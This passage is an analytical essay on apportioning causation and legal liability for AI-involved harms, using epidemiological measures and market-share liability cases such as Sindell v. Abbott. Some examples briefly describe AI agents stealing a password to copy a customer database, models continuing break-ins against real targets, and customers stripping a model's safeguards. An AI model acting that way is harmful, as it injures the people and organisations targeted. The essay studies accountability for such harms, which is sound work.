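"Without Model B" can mean several things. Höfler (2005) points out in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* that a causal effect is always relative to an alternative. A trial that compares a new drug with a placebo measures a different effect from one that compares it with an existing drug. For the nine victims, the figures might be as follows.

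| What the scammers would have used instead | How many of the nine would still have paid | Losses due to Model B, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | 9 | 0 |
| Messages they wrote themselves | 6 | 3 |
| No messages | 0 | 9 |

A regulator deciding whether to withdraw Model B alone needs the first row, because scammers would switch to another model. Someone studying what AI adds to fraud needs the second row. The third row measures the effect of the whole correspondence, most of which would have happened without AI.

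If five models could each have done the job, as in the first row, every provider can truthfully say that its own model made no difference, even though three people lost their money because of the models together. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) describes the same problem in disease. When a person has more than one sufficient cause of an illness, removing one would not have prevented the illness, so a study can make a true cause look harmless. The providers would be right that withdrawing one model would achieve little, but it doesn't follow that the model played no part.

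### When the shares add up to more than 100%

Source apportionment divides a whole into parts, so the shares add up to 100%, but shares of responsibility for necessary causes can add up to more. *The causal pie model* uses Rothman's example of a lamp that needs a bulb, wiring, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source to shine. The light goes out if any one of the five is removed, so each is 100% responsible and the total is 500%.

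Suppose one AI agent finds a password and another uses it to copy a customer database. If neither could have done the other's job, removing either would have prevented the theft, so each is responsible for 100% of it. Now suppose that out of 100 thefts, 60 needed both agents, 25 needed only the first and 15 needed only the second. Removing the first agent would have prevented 85 thefts and removing the second would have prevented 75, so their shares add up to 160%. If instead both agents had copied the same database independently, removing just one would have prevented nothing, and their shares would add up to zero.

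OpenAI's records of which of its two models acted in the Hugging Face break-in could therefore be used to divide the actions between the models, but not to determine how much each model contributed to causing the break-in. Counting actions also would not reveal a single step that all the later ones depended on.

If courts and insurers still want shares that add up to 100%, they need a rule for dividing responsibility, because the facts about cause don't determine the division. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes dividing it by how far the intentions of each party, from the training data supplier to the user, shaped the harmful output. *Operational Agency* (2026) would judge the developer by the system's characteristics at deployment and the user by what they did with a system of that kind. Two courts that agree on every fact could therefore reach different percentages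 if they use different rules.

### When the fault lay outside the model

A correct attribution can also lead investigators to the wrong component, as could have happened after Grok's system prompt changed in May 2025.

If investigators can still run the system, they can change one component at a time. Suppose a customer-service bot starts revealing private data after its operator changes its instructions. The investigators could run 1,000 test conversations with each combination of model and instructions and count the leaks.

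| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (in use at the time) | 1 | 120 |
| Model B, if the instructions are at fault | 1 | 115 |
| Model B, if the combination is at fault | 1 | 2 |

In the first possible result for Model B, changing the model makes almost no difference, so the operator should correct the instructions. In the second, the leaks occur only when Model A is combined with the new instructions, so changing either would stop them. Output fingerprints would be the same in both cases.

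The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 also had more than one necessary cause. Correcting the setup mistake that connected the models to the internet would have prevented the harm, and so would using a model that stopped when it found evidence that its targets were real.

The law may divide responsibility differently in such cases. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues that if a customer removes the safeguards from a model it accesses through an API, the developer should bear less liability and the deployer or user should bear more.

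### The attributable fraction

Often there is no single incident to reconstruct, only a higher rate of failure. Suppose a company assigns similar tasks at random to staff who use a model and staff who don't, and 3% of tasks fail with the model and 2% without it. Epidemiologists would calculate the *attributable fraction*:

AF = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (3% − 2%) / 3% = 1/3

Here p₁ is the failure rate with the model and p₀ is the rate without it. For every 30 failures the company has with the model, it would have had 20 without it, an excess of ten.

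It doesn't follow that the model caused exactly ten. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the *probability of necessity*, PN, as the probability that a failure would not have happened without the model, given that the staff used the model and the task failed. They prove that, in a fair comparison like this one,

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

If 3% of tasks fail with the model and 2% fail without it, PN is between one-third and one. The range is wide because the model may prevent some failures while causing others. In each of the three rows below, 20 of 1,000 tasks would fail without the model and 30 would fail with it.

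| Failures the model prevents | New failures it causes | Share of the 30 failures due to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 33% |
| 10 | 20 | 67% |
| 20 | 30 | 100% |

At least a third of the failures are due to the model, but a larger trial would not show which row is true. If the model never prevents a failure, the first row applies and PN is exactly one-third. Even then, we can't tell from the rates which ten of the 30 failures the model caused.

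Other evidence can narrow the range. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops ways to tighten such bounds using partial knowledge of how causes and effects connect. For example, if logs showed that 12 of the 30 tasks had failed before anyone used the model's output, the model could have caused at most 18 of the failures, or 60%. Investigators can also sometimes rerun a software task without the model, but they can't do the same for a person who received a scam message.

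### When people choose whether to use the model

Outside a trial, the model might have a higher failure rate because people use it mainly for difficult tasks. Combining a trial with records of ordinary use can correct for this. Tian and Pearl illustrate the method with invented data about a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 patients per 1,000 died with the drug and 14 per 1,000 died without it. Another 2,000 patients chose for themselves whether to take it. Two of the 1,000 who took it died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who didn't.

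The trial implies that about 28 of those 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died already account for all of those deaths, so the two users who died would have survived without it. PN is therefore 100%, although the trial's attributable fraction is only (16 − 14) / 16, or 12.5%. Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to give this result, and real data would usually give only a range for PN. To do the same for a language model, an investigator would need a randomised trial and usage records for the same kind of people and tasks.

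### Failures that the model brings forward

The attributable fraction misses another kind of harm. In 1988 Greenland and Robins distinguished the *excess fraction*, which is what epidemiologists usually estimate, from the *etiologic fraction*, the proportion of cases in which the exposure played a causal part. *Causal models in epidemiology* explains that the usual formulas can't account for cases that would have occurred anyway, but later. In Höfler's notation,

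excess fraction ≈ C₂ / Cₜ

etiologic fraction = (C₁ + C₂) / Cₜ

where C₂ is the number of cases that would never have happened without the exposure, C₁ is the number that it brought forward, and Cₜ is the total among those exposed. If the model caused ten of the 30 failures outright and brought forward another 12 that staff would have caused later in the same year, the excess fraction is 33% and the etiologic fraction is 73%. A bank that loses money in March instead of November may not care much about the difference, but a patient who dies a year early has lost a year of life.

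Civil courts usually ask whether causation is more probable than not. According to Tian and Pearl, they have often required the exposure to at least double the risk, because PN must then exceed 50% if the comparison is fair. The model in the example multiplies the risk by only 1.5, but PN could still exceed 50%, because the formula gives only its minimum. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean smoking case, likewise says that when the risk less than doubles, the statistics alone don't settle whether causation is more likely than not.

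The attributable fraction also doesn't predict how many failures banning the model would prevent. If staff used the model for half of all tasks, the overall failure rate would be 2.5%, and the model's excess would be (2.5% − 2%) / 2.5%, or 20% of all failures. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) argues that such a figure has to be tied to a specific intervention. A ban would prevent that 20% only if staff went back to working without AI instead of switching to another model.

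### Market-share liability

Sometimes a court is satisfied that a type of product caused an injury, but nobody can identify the maker. The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) dealt with DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, but only after ten years or more. About 200 companies had made it, and Judith Sindell could not find out which one had made the pills her mother took.

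An earlier Californian case, *Summers v. Tice*, offered a partial precedent. Two hunters had fired carelessly towards a third man, and one shot hit his eye. As nobody could tell whose it was, the court held both liable unless one could prove his innocence. But both hunters were in court, whereas the company that had injured Sindell might not be among those she had sued. By four votes to three, the judges therefore made each company liable only for its share of the market, on these conditions:

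- The companies made the drug from an identical formula.
- The victim is not to blame for being unable to identify the maker.
- The companies in court account for a substantial share of the market.
- Any company can escape by proving that it could not have made the pills in question.

Sindell still had to prove that the companies had acted wrongfully and that DES had injured her.

The rule is a form of source apportionment. Suppose 1,000 women each win $1 million, and one company made 4% of the DES. That company pays $40,000 in every case, or $40 million in total. It would have paid the same total if the courts had traced exactly 40 of the injuries to it. The total can therefore be right even though nobody knows which 40 women the company injured.

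Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company might have to pay even when it very probably had not caused the plaintiff's injury. The majority answered that each company's payments would roughly match the harm it had done overall. Richardson also complained that the majority had not defined "substantial", and that companies within reach of Californian courts would pay for those that weren't. With language models, the share of harm from sources that can't be made to pay could be large. If models running on scammers' own computers produced 40% of a set of scam messages, and the providers of the other models had to cover all the losses, each would pay two-thirds more than its share.

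Courts have rarely extended the rule. Rostron (2004) found in *Beyond Market Share Liability* that in nearly 25 years courts had applied it to only a handful of other products, including a vaccine and asbestos brake pads. In 2001 the New York Court of Appeals refused to apply it to handguns in *Hamilton v Beretta U.S.A. Corp*. One reason, Hausman reported in *Small Arms Review*, was that guns are not identical, interchangeable products.

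### Are AI models interchangeable?

Rostron separates three meanings of "interchangeable" that courts have confused.

| Meaning | DES | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| One can do another's job | Yes. Pharmacists supplied whichever brand they had | Often, for a task such as writing scam messages |
| Nobody can tell them apart | Only partly. Pills differed in shape and colour | Often true of short messages, less so of long, unedited text |
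| They carry the same risk | Yes, because the formula was the same | Usually not. Models differ in training and in what they refuse to do |

Only equal risk is essential, because without it a company's share of sales is a poor guide to its share of the harm. Two models could write indistinguishable scam messages but pose different risks, if one refused most requests for them and the other refused none. The closest equivalent to DES is one set of weights that several providers serve with the same settings and safeguards.

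Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, nevertheless argues that market-share liability suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their algorithms are similar, and some harms may take years to appear. Lior adds that the rule would encourage companies to keep track of their products. This last argument is the strongest, since a provider with complete logs could prove that its model had not written a particular message. But similar algorithms don't guarantee similar risks, and a scam victim usually discovers the loss much sooner than a DES daughter discovered her cancer.

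Rostron's alternative keeps proportional liability but bases it on risk. Suppose Model A handles 60% of tasks of some type and causes harm in 1% of them, while Model B handles 40% and causes harm in 3%. Out of every 1,000 tasks, A causes 6 harms and B causes 12. B should therefore pay two-thirds of the damages, although its market share is 40%. The harm rates would have to come from tests that resemble real use.

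Rostron suggests dividing liability for untraceable gun injuries in proportion to the traceable ones. This would work badly for AI coding tools. Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 flaws that Georgia Tech's tracker had linked to AI tools in March 2026, largely because it signs its work. Dividing liability by those figures would hold its provider liable for 77% of the untraced flaws as well, and would give every company a reason to stop its tools from signing their work.

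Rostron also accepts that proportional liability can't help when a defect is limited to one or a few makers, or when it is uncertain whether the product caused the injury at all. Many AI incidents have one of these problems. A compensation fund could pay victims without resolving either. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* cites the American fund for vaccine injuries, where about 60% of awards come from settlements that leave open whether the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could compensate people who lost money to AI-written scams, but its payments wouldn't show developers which model, prompt or safeguard to change.
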